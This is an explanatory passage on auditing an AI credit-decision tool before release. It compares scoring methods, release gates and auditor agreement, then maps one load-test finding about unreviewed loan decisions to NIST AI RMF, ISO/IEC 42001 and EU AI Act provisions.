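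*LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) gives a real example of an average hiding a weakness. It describes a way of testing applications that answer questions using documents they look up, and it combines several measures into a weighted readiness score. One measure is faithfulness, or how closely the answers stick to the documents. In tests on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, the highest-scoring run had a faithfulness of 0.727 and a readiness score of 0.860. Another run had a faithfulness of only 0.501 but still scored 0.814, partly because it was faster and found relevant documents slightly more often. That trade-off might suit a search tool, but it would be a poor one for a tool that writes reasons for refusing a loan.

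As a safeguard, the harness tests whether changing the weights changes which runs score highest. The bank's auditor could do the same by recalculating the total under several reasonable sets of weights. If the tool passes under some and fails under others, the committee should see the range of totals.

### Scoring by the weakest area

An older method avoids weights by taking the lowest section score. *The ML Test Score*, published in 2017 by Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google, lists 28 tests and monitoring needs for machine-learning systems, drawn from experience with systems in use. Four sections of seven tests cover data, models, infrastructure and monitoring. According to the blog post *What is your ML Test Score?*, a team earns half a point for running a test by hand and circulating the documented results, and a full point for a system that runs the test automatically and repeatedly.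 The team adds up the points in each section, and the lowest of the four sums is its final score. For example, a team with 6, 5.5 and 7 points in three sections but 1 in monitoring scores 1.

This rule gives a team a strong reason to work on whatever it has neglected. But a team earns points for running the tests, so the score measures how thoroughly it tests its system and is closer to an evidence grade than to a result. A team could automate all 28 tests, get a perfect score and still have a model that performs badly on some of them.

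The list also predates today's generative AI. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) notes that the list focuses on traditional machine learning, and proposes using automated tests to decide whether to release language-model applications. Newer scales also score the text a model produces. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026), a scale for financial work, rates outputs from 0 ("unusable") to 5 ("production-grade"). Its criteria include whether the model avoided unsupported assumptions, whether a person could verify the output, and whether the model completed every required step, which a test of only the final answer would not check.

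Kim and colleagues use a weakest-area rule in their prototype for third-party assurance. The assessor grades 41 topics across five stages of a system's life, from its purpose to its monitoring. Each topic gets two grades from 1 ("lagging") to 4 ("industry-leading"), one for the process the team followed and one for the outcome. All topics count equally. If any of the 82 grades is "lagging", the system's overall score can be at most 2 out of 4, which is below baseline industry expectations.

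With so many grades, even a low error rate can make the overall rating wrong. If an assessor had a 1% chance of wrongly marking each one "lagging", and the errors were independent, a system that deserved a higher rating would have a 56% chance of dropping to 2 by mistake. The overall rating also mixes the assessor's access to evidence with the system's results. A 1 means the assessor had inadequate access to at least one topic, so a system rated 1 could be better than a system rated 2.

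For the two pilots, the researchers interviewed four people involved with the document tagger and seven with the housing tool. The interviews uncovered problems. A designer of the tagger, which the company had already withdrawn, said the team had ended up "building something that no one was asking for". But the pilots didn't collect data, measurements of model performance or project documents, so they tested the process grades much better than the outcome grades. Kim and colleagues also gave a short presentation of the prototype to six experts, whom they had recruited through their own contacts and referrals. The experts mostly expected it to be usable, though some warned that assessors might judge inconsistently.

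The loan tool's weakest-area score falls from 75%, set by security, to 25%, set by the human check. Changing the weights can't raise it. But a tool that scored 1 in all four areas would also get 25%, and the bank could make large improvements in the other three areas without raising the score.

### Release gates

A release gate is a criterion that the tool must meet before release, whatever its total score. The bank could require the human check to have a result and an evidence grade of at least 3 each. After the load test, the gate blocks release because the result is only 1. It would have blocked release before the load test too, because the documents earned an evidence grade of only 2.

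| Method | Human check assessed on paper | After the load test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 94% | 75% | Good areas can hide a bad one. |
| Weakest area | 75% | 25% | One wrong grade can decide the total. |
| Gate on the human check | Blocks release: evidence too weak | Blocks release: result too poor | Somebody has to choose the threshold. |

The requirement for evidence is the most useful part of this gate, because without it a bank could pass by never running the trial. With a pass mark of 70%, the tool would have passed on paper under both numerical methods.

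Gates have sharp cutoffs, however, so chance can decide whether a result passes. The scope statement requires reviewers to catch at least 90 of 100 planted errors. Reviewers who catch 90% of errors in the long run would miss that target in about 42% of trials, while reviewers who catch only 85% would meet it in about 10%. Planting more errors, spread over more days, would reduce the effect of chance.

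A bank with 40 gates would almost never release anything, and its managers would probably start to grant exceptions. Gates therefore make most sense for failures that good performance elsewhere can't make up for. For example, an accurate scoring model doesn't help an applicant whose refusal was sent out unchecked. An error message that reveals too much doesn't need a gate and can go on the list of repairs.

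### Whether two auditors would agree

If a second auditor would have given the human check a 3, whether the system passes the gate depends on which auditor the bank hired. To check for this, two auditors should score the same evidence without seeing each other's marks. The simplest measure is the share of items on which they agree, but as with model graders, this can make the scoring look more reliable than it is when most items get the same mark.

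Suppose two auditors each judge whether the bank meets 50 requirements. They agree that it meets 40 and misses two, and they disagree about eight, four in each direction. That is 84% agreement. But each auditor marked 44 of the 50 as met, so if they had handed out those marks at random, they would still have agreed about 79% of the time (0.88² + 0.12²). Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

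κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In the example, kappa is about 0.24, which is poor. Each auditor found six unmet requirements, but only two were the same. The estimate is also very uncertain with 50 items (95% confidence interval roughly −0.2 to 0.7), so the auditors should publish the counts as well.

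For scores from 0 to 4, a weighted kappa is usually better because it treats a disagreement between 1 and 4 as more serious than one between 3 and 4. If the auditors differ on a gate, they should find out whether they read the scale differently or noticed different evidence, and run another test if they still disagree. They should not average their scores, because a 1 and a 3 would become a 2, which neither of them believes is right.

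Bhaladhare's thesis includes a check of whether different scorers agree. A graduate student with some experience of security audits and a professional with a background in compliance independently scored all 30 controls for each of the three invented organisations. They gave the same score in 65 of the 90 cases (72.2%) and differed by more than one point in only two.

The assessors' overall agreement of 72.2% is not corrected for chance. For the third organisation, a bank with strong controls, the thesis gives enough detail to calculate the correction, because it lists how many times each assessor used each score. One assessor gave a 4 to 22 of the 30 controls, and the other gave a 4 to 16. Chance alone would have produced about 46% agreement. If they also agreed on 72.2% of this organisation's controls, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would be about 0.49, a moderate result.

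The AI tool's score was within half a point of the two assessors' average 73 out of 90 times (81.1%). This was an easier test than the one for the assessors, whose scores had to match exactly, though Bhaladhare says the tool's figure compares favourably with theirs. When the assessors gave a 3 and a 4, their average was 3.5, so the tool counted as agreeing whether it chose 3 or 4. The assessors knew Bhaladhare and had seen the expected score ranges, which probably brought their scores closer together.

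Agreement between assessors doesn't prove that a score is right either. For two controls at the first organisation, the only evidence was a verbal claim. The written scale allows a 1 for this, and the tool gave a 1, but both assessors gave a 3 because the claim seemed specific and plausible. Bhaladhare suggests adjusting the tool to score more like the assessors. That would be a mistake for a readiness audit, because grading evidence is meant to stop a convincing account from getting the same score as a working control.

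The thesis reports overall scores of 23%, 33% and 71% for the three organisations, but the tool's average scores of 0.80, 2.20 and 4.03 out of 5 correspond to 16%, 44% and 81%. The order is the same either way, so the tool did distinguish weak, moderate and strong paperwork. But if the pass mark were 75%, the third organisation would fail on the reported score and pass on the one calculated from its average.

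Auditors can improve agreement by describing each score in words and giving an example, as the financial scale does. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for companies, advises that a model grading text should assess one quality at a time, because combining several produces inconsistent scores. The same is probably true of people. An auditor giving one mark for whether a refusal letter is "accurate and polite" has to decide how to score a polite letter that gives the wrong reason.

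A scoring guide can also make grading less accurate. Shen et al. found that guides written by language models without special care lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, a test for AI graders, from 55.6% to 42.9%, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of scoring guides. An auditor who asks a model to draft the scoring guide should therefore test the guide on a sample with known answers before using it.

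Two people who score the same folder of evidence test only the scoring. They might have collected different evidence if they had worked separately, as the missing files in Bhaladhare's trials suggest. For a more demanding check, the second auditor can repeat one important test from the beginning. That would be a lot of work for the full-day trial, but feasible for a sample of 50 applications.

### The case for and against scores

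Scoring lets a bank compare version 1.0 of its tool with version 1.1, as long as the tests and criteria stay the same. A written scale makes the assessment easier for others to repeat. Scores also make priorities clear. The loan tool's four results, for example, show that the error messages are not the first thing to fix.

However, most of these benefits come from the separate scores, and the total adds little. Comparing totals across different systems is especially doubtful, since a lending tool and an airport chatbot may both score 75% on different criteria.

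The total also looks more precise than it is. With four areas scored from 0 to 4, only 17 totals are possible, and a one-point disagreement about one area moves the total by about six percentage points. Scores with more decimal places can also be imprecise. In the SciFact tests reported in *LLM Readiness Harness*, the best run used a smaller version of GPT-4.1 and scored 0.860. Another run with the same model and number of retrieved documents but a different random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices) scored 0.818 and ranked seventh. The top ten scores ranged from 0.810 to 0.860, so most of the ranking could be due to chance.

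An average also gives every step on the scale the same weight. Raising the human check score from 1 to 2 might prevent many wrongful refusals, while raising the security score from 3 to 4 would only tidy up an error message, yet each adds one point.

Organisations can learn to produce what a scale rewards. Bhaladhare warns that bulky but empty paperwork could inflate scores on the thesis's scale, and Kim and colleagues worry that companies will use assurance to appear compliant. A scale that requires tests for its top grades is harder to exploit, but a bank that knew the trial's date could still bring in its fastest reviewers for the day. Surprise tests and ordinary staff rotas would make this harder.

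The auditor may also have reasons to be generous. A firm that hopes for next year's contract can gain by raising a 2 to a 3, and it can do this without anyone lying because many cases are borderline. Measuring agreement within the firm won't reveal this if all its staff are equally generous. A better check is to have an outsider with no prospect of work from the bank rescore a sample of the evidence. The auditor can make that possible by keeping the evidence, the grade and the reason for it together.

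A pass mark needs more justification than a score. If a vendor sells a scorecard on which 70% means "ready", the buyer should ask for published evidence that systems above the mark fail less often after release than systems below it. Without that evidence, the mark is just the vendor's opinion. Neither of the trials above provides such evidence. Bhaladhare compared a tool's scores with people's scores for invented organisations, and Kim and colleagues studied whether their prototype was usable and could uncover problems.

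The bank's committee would do best to ask for the four results with their evidence grades and use the gates to decide on release. It can use the average to track later versions of the same tool, as long as the areas and weights stay the same.

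## Mapping findings to NIST, ISO and EU requirements

The load test of the loan tool produced one finding serious enough to stop the release. When the office closed, the software sent out 80 of 800 referred decisions before any reviewer had checked them. The release committee can act on that without an outside framework, but the bank's compliance staff, its supervisor or an investor who buys its loans may want to know which published requirements the fault affects. To answer them, the auditor draws up a crosswalk, a table that links one control or finding to the matching requirements of several frameworks.

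The three frameworks that auditors most often map findings to differ in how binding they are. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance. ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary international standard that a company can be certified against. The EU's AI Act is law, and a company that breaks its rules on high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

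### NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It has four functions. GOVERN covers an organisation's policies, roles and culture, MAP covers the context and risks of a particular system, MEASURE covers testing and tracking those risks, and MANAGE covers deciding what to do about them. NIST divides the functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each describing an outcome to aim for.

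The NIST AI RMF has no pass mark, and NIST doesn't certify anyone against it. A vendor that advertises "NIST AI RMF compliance" has usually assessed itself or paid a firm that uses its own scoring scheme, so a buyer should ask which subcategories the assessment covered and what evidence it used. A contract can still make the framework binding between two parties.

Four subcategories bear closely on the bank's finding:

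- GOVERN 3.2 calls for policies and procedures that "define and differentiate roles and responsibilities" for people who work with AI systems and oversee them.
- MAP 3.5 calls for processes for human oversight that are "defined, assessed, and documented" in line with those policies.
- MEASURE 2.3 calls for measuring performance or assurance criteria and demonstrating them "for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)".
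- MANAGE 1.1 calls for a determination of whether the system achieves its purposes and "whether its development or deployment should proceed".

The four need different evidence, even though a crosswalk could list them all under "human oversight." A good policy document might be enough for GOVERN 3.2. MEASURE 2.3 needs something like the full-day trial, and MANAGE 1.1 needs a decision by somebody with the authority to make it.

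The wording of the NIST framework may change. NIST had already planned a formal review by 2028, and in July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. A crosswalk should therefore include the framework's version number, which is 1.0 in the bank's case.

### ISO/IEC 42001

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. As a management system standard, it sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes, not how a product performs. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the main requirements, from understanding the organisation's context to improving the management system over time. Annex A lists 38 controls under nine objectives. An organisation compares its controls with this list and must justify any it leaves out.

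Clause 8.1, on operation, requires the organisation to set criteria for its processes and control the processes according to those criteria. The organisation must also monitor whether its controls achieve the intended results and consider corrective action if they don't. Clause 9.1 requires it to decide what to monitor and measure, how and when. Under clause 10.2, if the organisation fails to meet a requirement (a "nonconformity"), it must correct the problem, deal with the consequences, consider how to remove the cause, and review whether the action worked.

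The controls for a system's life cycle are in section A.6 of the annex. Control A.6.2.4 requires the organisation to define and document its methods and criteria for verifying and validating a system. A.6.2.5 requires a deployment plan and assurance that the system meets the appropriate requirements before deployment. A.6.2.6 covers operation and monitoring, including repairs and updates. A.6.2.8 requires the organisation to determine when the system should record event logs, at minimum while it is in use.

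Independent bodies issue the certificates, following rules in a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. It applies to a stated scope, so a bank could hold one for its customer-service chatbots but not for its lending department. Even when the scope includes a tool, the certification auditor samples the organisation's processes and may never run the tool.

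A management system can also work well when a product fails. If the bank's own staff had found the 80 unchecked decisions in a trial, traced the cause and held back the release, a certification auditor could reasonably take this as evidence that the bank was following clause 10.2, even though the tool would be just as unfit for release.

### Why consumer credit scoring is high-risk

The AI Act applies its strictest rules for permitted systems to those it classes as high-risk. A system can fall into that class through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. Point 5(b) covers systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except for detecting financial fraud. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives "credit scoring denying citizens opportunity to obtain a loan" as an example of a high-risk use.

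The Act's recitals, which explain its reasons, note that a credit score can determine whether someone gets money, housing, electricity or a telephone line. A scoring system can also repeat old patterns of discrimination. The category covers only natural persons, so a tool that scored only limited companies would fall outside it.

Article 6 exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. The exemption is never available to a system that profiles people. Scoring an applicant's ability to repay is profiling, so a bank almost certainly couldn't use the exemption for a tool that merely "screens" applications.

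The Act divides duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses it. If the bank built its loan tool and lends to consumers in the EU, it is both. If it bought the finished tool from a vendor and used it under the vendor's name, the vendor would be the provider. The provider and the suppliers of the system's parts, such as its model, must agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help the suppliers will give.

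### The application dates

Many web pages still state that the high-risk rules apply from 2 August 2026. That was the original date for Annex III systems, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law numbered Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, has postponed it. The Official Journal text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, gives these dates:

| Systems | High-risk rules apply from |
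|---|---|
| Annex III uses, including consumer credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that EU product-safety law already regulates | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to the National Law Review. Its recitals attribute the heavier-than-expected compliance burden partly to late standards and to delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment.

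The date 2 August 2026 is partly right, which may be why it persists. It is still the Act's general date of application, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. The briefing wrongly says that Parliament and the Council adopted the Omnibus on 29 May. The official text is dated 8 July and records Parliament's position of 16 June and the Council's decision of 29 June. An auditor should take dates from the Official Journal and note when they last checked.

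In December 2026, the bank's finding is not a breach of the Act's high-risk rules, because they don't apply yet. If the bank releases version 1.0 before 2 December 2027, the rules will apply to it only if the bank significantly changes the design on or after that date. This gives companies a reason to release early. But a lender that later retrains its model or changes its referral process may well trigger the rules, and will then need evidence about the whole system. Collecting that evidence during an audit takes less work than reconstructing it afterwards.

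Since 2018, EU data protection law has restricted decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect people. These could include refusals that nobody checked and many of the 1,900 decisions an hour that the tool never refers to anyone. The bank's lawyers should look at this restriction before they spend much time on a 2027 deadline.

### What the Act requires of the system and the bank

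Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires a risk management process that continues throughout the system's life. As part of this process, the provider must test the system before release against metrics and thresholds it has already defined. A readiness auditor also sets criteria before testing, but the Act leaves the choice of thresholds largely to the provider.

Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically over its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation. Article 15 requires appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those arising from its interaction with people or other systems.

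The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stop it. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendation.

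The European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers their own duty to assign this oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for the task, and with "the necessary support". A bank with a well-designed review screen could fail this requirement if it had too few reviewers.

Article 17 requires providers to run a quality management system, including procedures for testing, managing data and assigning responsibility. Under the European Commission's *Article 17*, a financial institution that complies with the internal governance rules of EU financial services law counts as having met this duty, except for points (g), (h) and (i), on risk management, monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents. This relief is meant to avoid overlapping duties, according to a recital reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. It doesn't extend to Article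 14, so complying with banking rules on governance would not excuse the unchecked decisions.

### When a provider may assess itself

Before putting a high-risk system into service, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the legal requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out who does the assessment. For credit scoring and everything else in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, the provider follows a procedure called internal control, with no outside assessor. For biometric systems, in point 1, the provider can choose internal control only if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise it must involve a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess conformity.

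The bank may assess its own lending tool even if no harmonised standard exists, whereas the provider of a biometric system would then have to hire a notified body. The bank must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the tool. The Commission can extend outside assessment to Annex III uses other than biometrics, after considering how well internal control works and whether enough notified bodies are available.

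*Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act's annex, lists the steps of internal control. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It then "examines the information contained in the technical documentation" to assess the system against the requirements, and checks that its development process and monitoring plans are consistent with that documentation. Afterwards, it signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database.

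Read on its own, this procedure looks very much like a policy review. It covers testing through the technical documentation, which must include test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. If those reports describe a quiet test with ten applications, a provider could complete every step without discovering what its software does at closing time. A readiness audit can improve the test reports, but it doesn't replace the declaration, for which the provider remains responsible.

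The argument for self-assessment is that the bank knows its tool best and notified bodies are scarce, but self-assessment also lets the people who want to launch the tool decide whether it complies. The bank's supervisor can still investigate after release. For a tool like this, that would normally be the authority that already supervises the bank's financial services. The Omnibus keeps this arrangement but moves some other enforcement to the Commission's AI Office.

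### What a harmonised standard adds

The Act states its requirements in general terms, such as "appropriate" accuracy, and technical standards are meant to supply the detail. A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body develops at the Commission's request. As the Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman, it reviews the finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal.

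A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities assume that its system meets the requirements only to the extent that the standard covers them. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't has to justify its own method. That could mean a long argument about what "effectively overseen" means for six people working through a queue.

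CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies responsible for the harmonised standards on high-risk AI, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, only one of these standards existed and the rest were still in development, according to European Parliament Research. The bank therefore has no harmonised standard yet for testing human oversight under Article 14.

The one standard is EN 18286, on quality management systems. It is no longer a draft, though many articles and vendors' pages still call it "prEN 18286", where "pr" marks a draft. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026. The Official Journal published the reference on 14 October, in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

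According to CEN-CENELEC, EN 18286 covers governance, life-cycle control and documentation, and offers a clearer route to showing conformity with Article 17 in particular. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything", which is far too strong for anyone who wants to know whether a particular tool works. A provider could follow the standard fully and still have a review queue that clears items without anyone reviewing them.

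The exact legal effect of EN 18286 is also hard to state. In its request for the standards, the European Commission describes the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for systems. Article 17 is in a different section, on the duties of providers and deployers. However, the Omnibus added a passage on future standards that mentions a presumption of conformity with both sections. A provider that wants to rely on EN 18286 should check what the Implementing Decision covers. This matters less for a bank, because complying with financial services law already meets most of Article 17, but the bank must still take harmonised standards into account.

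### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption

Under the EU AI Act, a standard can give a presumption of conformity only if its reference is published in the Official Journal, and the reference for ISO/IEC 42001 is not. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore has to show that it meets the Act's requirements in the same way as a company without one.

ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation set its own criteria for acceptable risk and leave out controls if it can justify doing so. The EU AI Act defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, focuses on health, safety and fundamental rights, and doesn't let a provider of a high-risk system opt out of human oversight. ISO/IEC 42001 does require organisations to assess a system's consequences for individuals and society, but a certification auditor checks whether the organisation carried out that assessment and acted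 on it, not whether the system meets the Act's human oversight requirements in Article 14.

A certified company will probably have procedures for internal audits, document control and corrective action that it can reuse under Article 17. A buyer can reasonably treat the certificate as evidence that the vendor has working processes for AI, as long as the vendor also shows test results for the product on sale.

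### How to map a finding

The auditor first writes the finding without mentioning any framework:

*At forecast peak demand, version 1.0 sent out 80 of 800 referred decisions without a reviewer's sign-off. The agreed criterion allowed none. The team received 100 cases an hour and could check 90, and the queue software sends out whatever is left when the office closes. The bank could therefore refuse a loan in error without anyone having looked at the application.*

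If the auditor had written "non-compliance with Article 14" instead, the bank might have spent weeks disputing the law before anyone repaired the queue. The finding would also have become confusing when the dates moved, whereas a description of the fault itself stays true even if the regulations change.

Next, the auditor looks up the exact provision in the current text. "ISO 42001, monitoring" is too vague, because clause 9.1 and control A.6.2.6 both concern monitoring, and they require different things. The auditor then marks how closely the finding bears on the provision:

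- **Direct:** the finding by itself supports a conclusion about whether the bank meets the provision, or a central part of it.
- **Partial:** the finding answers part of the question, and the rest needs other evidence.
- **Supporting:** the finding is useful for doing what the provision requires, but leaves open whether the bank has done it.

Finally, the auditor lists the missing evidence. This is usually the most useful column, since the bank can use it to decide what to do next. A second person should mark the links independently, because the categories leave room for judgement.

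| Provision | Link | What the finding contributes | Evidence still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NIST AI RMF 1.0** | | | |
| GOVERN 3.2, oversight roles | Supporting | The reviewers have a defined role, but the trial did not examine the policy. | Who must act when the queue outgrows the team |
| MAP 3.5, oversight processes | Partial | The bank defined and documented the check, and the trial assessed it. | The bank's plan to reassess the check after repairs |
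| MEASURE 2.3, measurement in realistic conditions | Direct | The trial measured the criterion at forecast peak demand, and the tool missed it. | Results from other days and with a reviewer absent |
| MANAGE 1.1, decision to proceed | Supporting | The committee has a reason not to release version 1.0. | The committee's recorded decision |
| **ISO/IEC 42001:2023** | | | |
| Clause 8.1, operation | Partial | A planned control did not achieve its intended result in a trial. | Proof that the check is one of the bank's chosen risk controls; operating records |
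| Clause 9.1, monitoring | Supporting | The bank has a first measurement of unchecked decisions. | A plan for measuring them after release |
| Clause 10.2, corrective action | Supporting | The bank has a fault to correct and two known causes. | The repair and a test showing that it worked |
| A.6.2.4, verification and validation | Partial | The bank and the auditor set a criterion for the check and tested it. | Criteria and tests for the tool's other requirements |
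| A.6.2.5, deployment | Direct | The tool does not meet one of the bank's own requirements for release. | A successful trial of the repaired version |
| A.6.2.6, operation and monitoring | Supporting | The bank knows that it must watch for unsigned decisions. | An alarm for them and a test of that alarm |
| A.6.2.8, event logs | Supporting | The log recorded the decisions, which helped the auditor count those without a sign-off. | The bank's decision on when to keep logs |
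| **EU AI Act** | | | |
| Article 9, risk management | Partial | A test with a preset threshold revealed a risk that the bank does not control. | A risk file with the new measure and a judgement on the remaining risk |
| Article 12, record-keeping | Supporting | The log can show which decisions had no reviewer. | Proof that logging covers all the events the article requires |
| Article 14, human oversight | Direct | In 80 cases, the reviewers had no chance to override the tool before its decision took effect. | A successful trial of the repaired queue |
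| Article 15, robustness | Partial | The software dealt with an overfull queue by skipping the check. | Results for other faults, and for accuracy and security |
| Article 17, quality management | Supporting | The bank's own procedures had not caught the fault. | The procedures themselves, and proof of compliance with banking rules on governance |
| Article 26, deployers' duties | Partial | Six reviewers could not keep up with the forecast caseload. | A staffing plan, training records and proof that reviewers may overrule the tool |

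### Judgements behind the links

A lawyer for the bank could dispute the link to Article 14. The Act requires people to verify each result only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The bank's tool assesses credit applications and is designed to decide 95% of them alone. Article 14 also mentions reversing an output, which staff could do the next morning.

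The link to Article 14 is still direct, because the bank chose the check on referred cases as its oversight measure and the software bypassed it whenever the team fell behind. If the bank had instead chosen to review a daily sample and correct any errors, the same 80 decisions might not count against compliance with Article 14. They would still break the bank's own rule, which is stricter than the Act.

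The link to MEASURE 2.3 shows why the marks can't also serve as grades. The trial is good evidence that the bank measured its human check in realistic conditions, which is a large part of what the subcategory calls for. In a crosswalk that uses a green tick for "evidence available", this row would therefore get a tick for the trial even though the tool failed it. The table needs to give the result in words or in a separate column.

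Different parties are also responsible for the finding's two causes. The software sends out unreviewed decisions at closing time, which is a design fault and so the provider's responsibility under Article 14. Having too few reviewers is the deployer's responsibility under Article 26. The bank is both provider and deployer, so it has to fix both causes. If it had bought the tool, it could demand that the vendor repair the queue but would have to find the extra reviewers itself.

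Repairing the fault wouldn't complete the table either. Suppose the bank holds queued decisions overnight and hires two more reviewers, and a repeat trial finds no unchecked decisions. The three direct links would then count in the bank's favour, but the supporting rows would still lack a recorded committee decision, a monitoring plan and an alarm.

For Articles 12 and 14, the bank also needs more than a list of signatures. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the Commission-hosted platform Futurium, distinguishes documenting that oversight occurred from showing how it was carried out. The post is one contributor's view, not official guidance. The earlier log test, in which staff reconstruct decisions from the records, would provide evidence of how oversight was carried out.

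### How crosswalks mislead

The most common mistake is to treat two requirements as equivalent because they cover the same topic. ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act both deal with logs, so a crosswalk will usually put control A.6.2.8 beside Article 12. The ISO control largely lets the organisation decide what to record, but Article 12 specifies purposes that the log must serve, including identifying situations in which the system may present a risk. A log of only the time and outcome of each loan decision might satisfy the organisation's own plan under the ISO control but would probably not meet Article 12.

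The error grows when people chain crosswalks. One table might link a bank's oversight policy to GOVERN 3.2, and another might link GOVERN 3.2 to Article 14 because both concern oversight. Someone who combines them will conclude that the policy meets Article 14, but the first link is based on how roles are assigned and the second only on a shared subject. The audit's table should therefore link each finding directly to the provision.

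Many organisations publish crosswalks that help readers find the relevant provisions, including NIST and the makers of AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. Crosswalks can't show whether a particular company meets those provisions, and they go out of date. One comparison that NIST released with its framework in January 2023 used the Commission's proposed text of the AI Act, because the final version didn't appear until about 18 months later. A table from early 2026 may cite the right articles but give dates that are no longer correct.

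A full table can also make a small amount of evidence look like a lot. Even if the bank had never run its trial, it could have filled all 17 rows by citing its written rule, the staff rota and a few procedures. The rule might appear ten times, but it would still be one document with no information about closing time. The table can overstate problems too, since the three direct links now show three failures but the bank has only one fault to repair.

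Percentages can hide a serious gap in testing. Suppose a vendor links 40 requirements to eight controls, five to each, and has tested every control except the human check. It could truthfully report that it has mapped 100% of the requirements. A more careful vendor would report test evidence for 35 of the 40, or 88%, which makes the gap sound minor. A buyer couldn't tell from either figure that nobody has tested the human check, which is the only safeguard against refusing an applicant because of a wrong score.

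The remedy is to add to each row the exact claim the evidence supports and the evidence grade from the previous section. Without the trial, the row for Article 14 would read "a person checks every referred application at peak demand: grade 2, documents only". The bank could then sort the table by grade to put untested controls first.

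## Deciding on release and keeping the result current

The auditor describes the fault from the bank's load test and adds a severity, an owner and a date, because the release committee needs a report that somebody can act on.

### The written finding

| Part | Entry for the loan tool |
|---|---|
| Criterion | At 2,000 applications an hour, the software sends out no referred decision before a reviewer has checked it and signed it off. |
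| Evidence | In an eight-hour trial of version 1.0 on 2 December 2026, the software sent out 80 of 800 referred decisions without a sign-off (evidence grade 3). |
| Cause | The queue software sends out whatever is left when the office closes. The team receives 100 cases an hour and can check 90. |
| Consequence | The bank could refuse a loan in error without anyone having looked at the application. |
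| Severity | High: blocks release |
| Owner | The head of consumer lending |
| Date | Repair ready for the auditor's retest by 29 January 2027 |

Auditors sometimes write a cause that only restates the failure, such as "insufficient oversight". They can test a proposed cause by asking whether removing it would have prevented the failure. If the software had held the 80 decisions overnight, no unchecked decision would have gone out, though 80 people would have waited until morning. Hiring more reviewers would not have been enough, because a team handling 100 cases an hour at four minutes each would still have six or seven open at closing time, and the software would send those out too. The queue software caused the breach, and the shortage of staff made it about 12 times larger.

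A finding's severity depends on the harm it could cause, not on how hard it is to fix. If the tool were wrong about 2% of referred applications, the 80 unchecked decisions on a peak day would include one or two mistakes. That would be a serious finding even if a programmer could fix the queue in an afternoon.

One person with authority over both causes should own the finding. If it belonged to "lending and IT", each department could wait for the other to start.

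The reviewers' accuracy fell during the afternoon, but their total for the day met the criterion. The auditor should therefore report the fall as an observation rather than a finding, and look for it again in the retest.

### Release, limited release, conditions or delay

The bank's release gate rules out a full release of version 1.0, which leaves the committee with three other choices.

In a limited release, the bank could cap the tool at 1,200 applications an hour and send the rest through the old process. The reviewers would receive 60 cases an hour, which five people could handle if the sixth were ill. But they would still have about four cases open when the office closed, and the software would send out those four. The bank therefore has to fix the queue before even a limited release.

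Conditional release suits faults that will do little harm before they are fixed. For example, the committee could give the engineers 30 days to change the error messages that reveal the software's version. Each condition needs an owner, a deadline and a consequence, such as switching the tool off if the owner misses the deadline. Without a consequence, the bank has simply released the tool with a known fault. A promise to hire reviewers by the spring would be a poor condition for this tool, because applicants would bear the risk in the meantime.

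Delay also has drawbacks, because the old process makes mistakes and keeps people waiting. The committee should check how often the old process gets decisions wrong before treating delay as the safe option. Here the bank could repair and retest the queue within weeks, so delay is probably right.

### The price of two remedies

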